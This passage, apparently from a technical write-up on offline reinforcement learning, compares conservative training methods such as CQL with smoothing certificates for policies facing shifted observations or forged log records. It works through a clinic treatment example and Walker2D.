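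Conservative learning is most valuable when no useful certificate exists. In Walker2D, the policy receives seventeen readings at each step, and an episode can last 1,000 steps. Over a full episode, shifting every reading by 0.1 at each step adds up to a Euclidean distance of 13 standard deviations of the smoothing noise at $\sigma=1$, so the smoothing certificate for the whole episode is zero for any realistic policy. Training for smoothness can still make the robot fall less often, which may be enough for someone who can test the robot safely and repair it when it falls.

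A certificate is worth computing when somebody has to approve or reject a policy without a trial. Suppose the clinic requires a value of at least 0.75. Its smoothed policy has a value of 0.80 without an attack, and leaving sampling error aside, the certificate stays above 0.75 as long as the attacker's total shift is below 0.17. No setting of $\alpha$ in CQL would give the clinic such a limit. The clinic can then ask whoever maintains the measuring device whether larger shifts can be ruled out. If they can't, the certificate does not support approval.

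CQL's own value estimate is a poor substitute for a lower confidence limit. It has no stated confidence level, and it is computed from the same data used to choose the policy. In the example with forged records, it was 0.83 for an action whose true value was 0.1.

### Using both

The two approaches can be combined because a certificate doesn't depend on how the policy was trained. The clinic can train a policy conservatively on data from half its patients and certify it on data from the other half. Yao and Du's intervals had about the same length for policies from BCQ and CQL, so the clinic can choose between those two learners based on their returns.

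Conservative training can also improve the certificate, because a policy that stays closer to the log is easier to evaluate. At $\alpha=0.1$, the clinic's largest correction ratio falls from 3.8 to 1.9 and the effective sample size rises from 516 rows to about 830. On this log, however, the cautious policy's value is only 0.76, which is below the lower limit of 0.79 for the policy that treats every ill patient. Conservative training could be worthwhile if the log contained far fewer treated patients. To choose between policies, the clinic can compute lower limits for several values of $\alpha$ on the training half, then certify only the policy with the highest limit on the other half.

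Smoothing makes a policy take actions that the log hardly contains. RORL may help with this because it trains the policy to avoid unfamiliar actions when readings are slightly shifted. However, the benefit may be small because the noise used for a certificate is usually much larger than the shifts used in training.

Steier recommends using estimated correction ratios or leverage scores to check support before trying to improve a policy. These measures show how far a new state-action pair lies from the recorded ones. If a clinic's data fail this check, the clinic would do better to collect more records than to tune the learner.

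If the log may contain false records, a conservative learner and a smoothing certificate can fail at the same time. The clinic then needs to allow for corruption both in the scores that choose the policy and in the lower limit that goes into the certificate. For the limit, it should set $k$ to the largest number of false records it cannot rule out. It can use a smaller $k$ for the scores, because a wrong choice there produces a worse policy, but a valid limit on the held-out patients will still hold for that policy.
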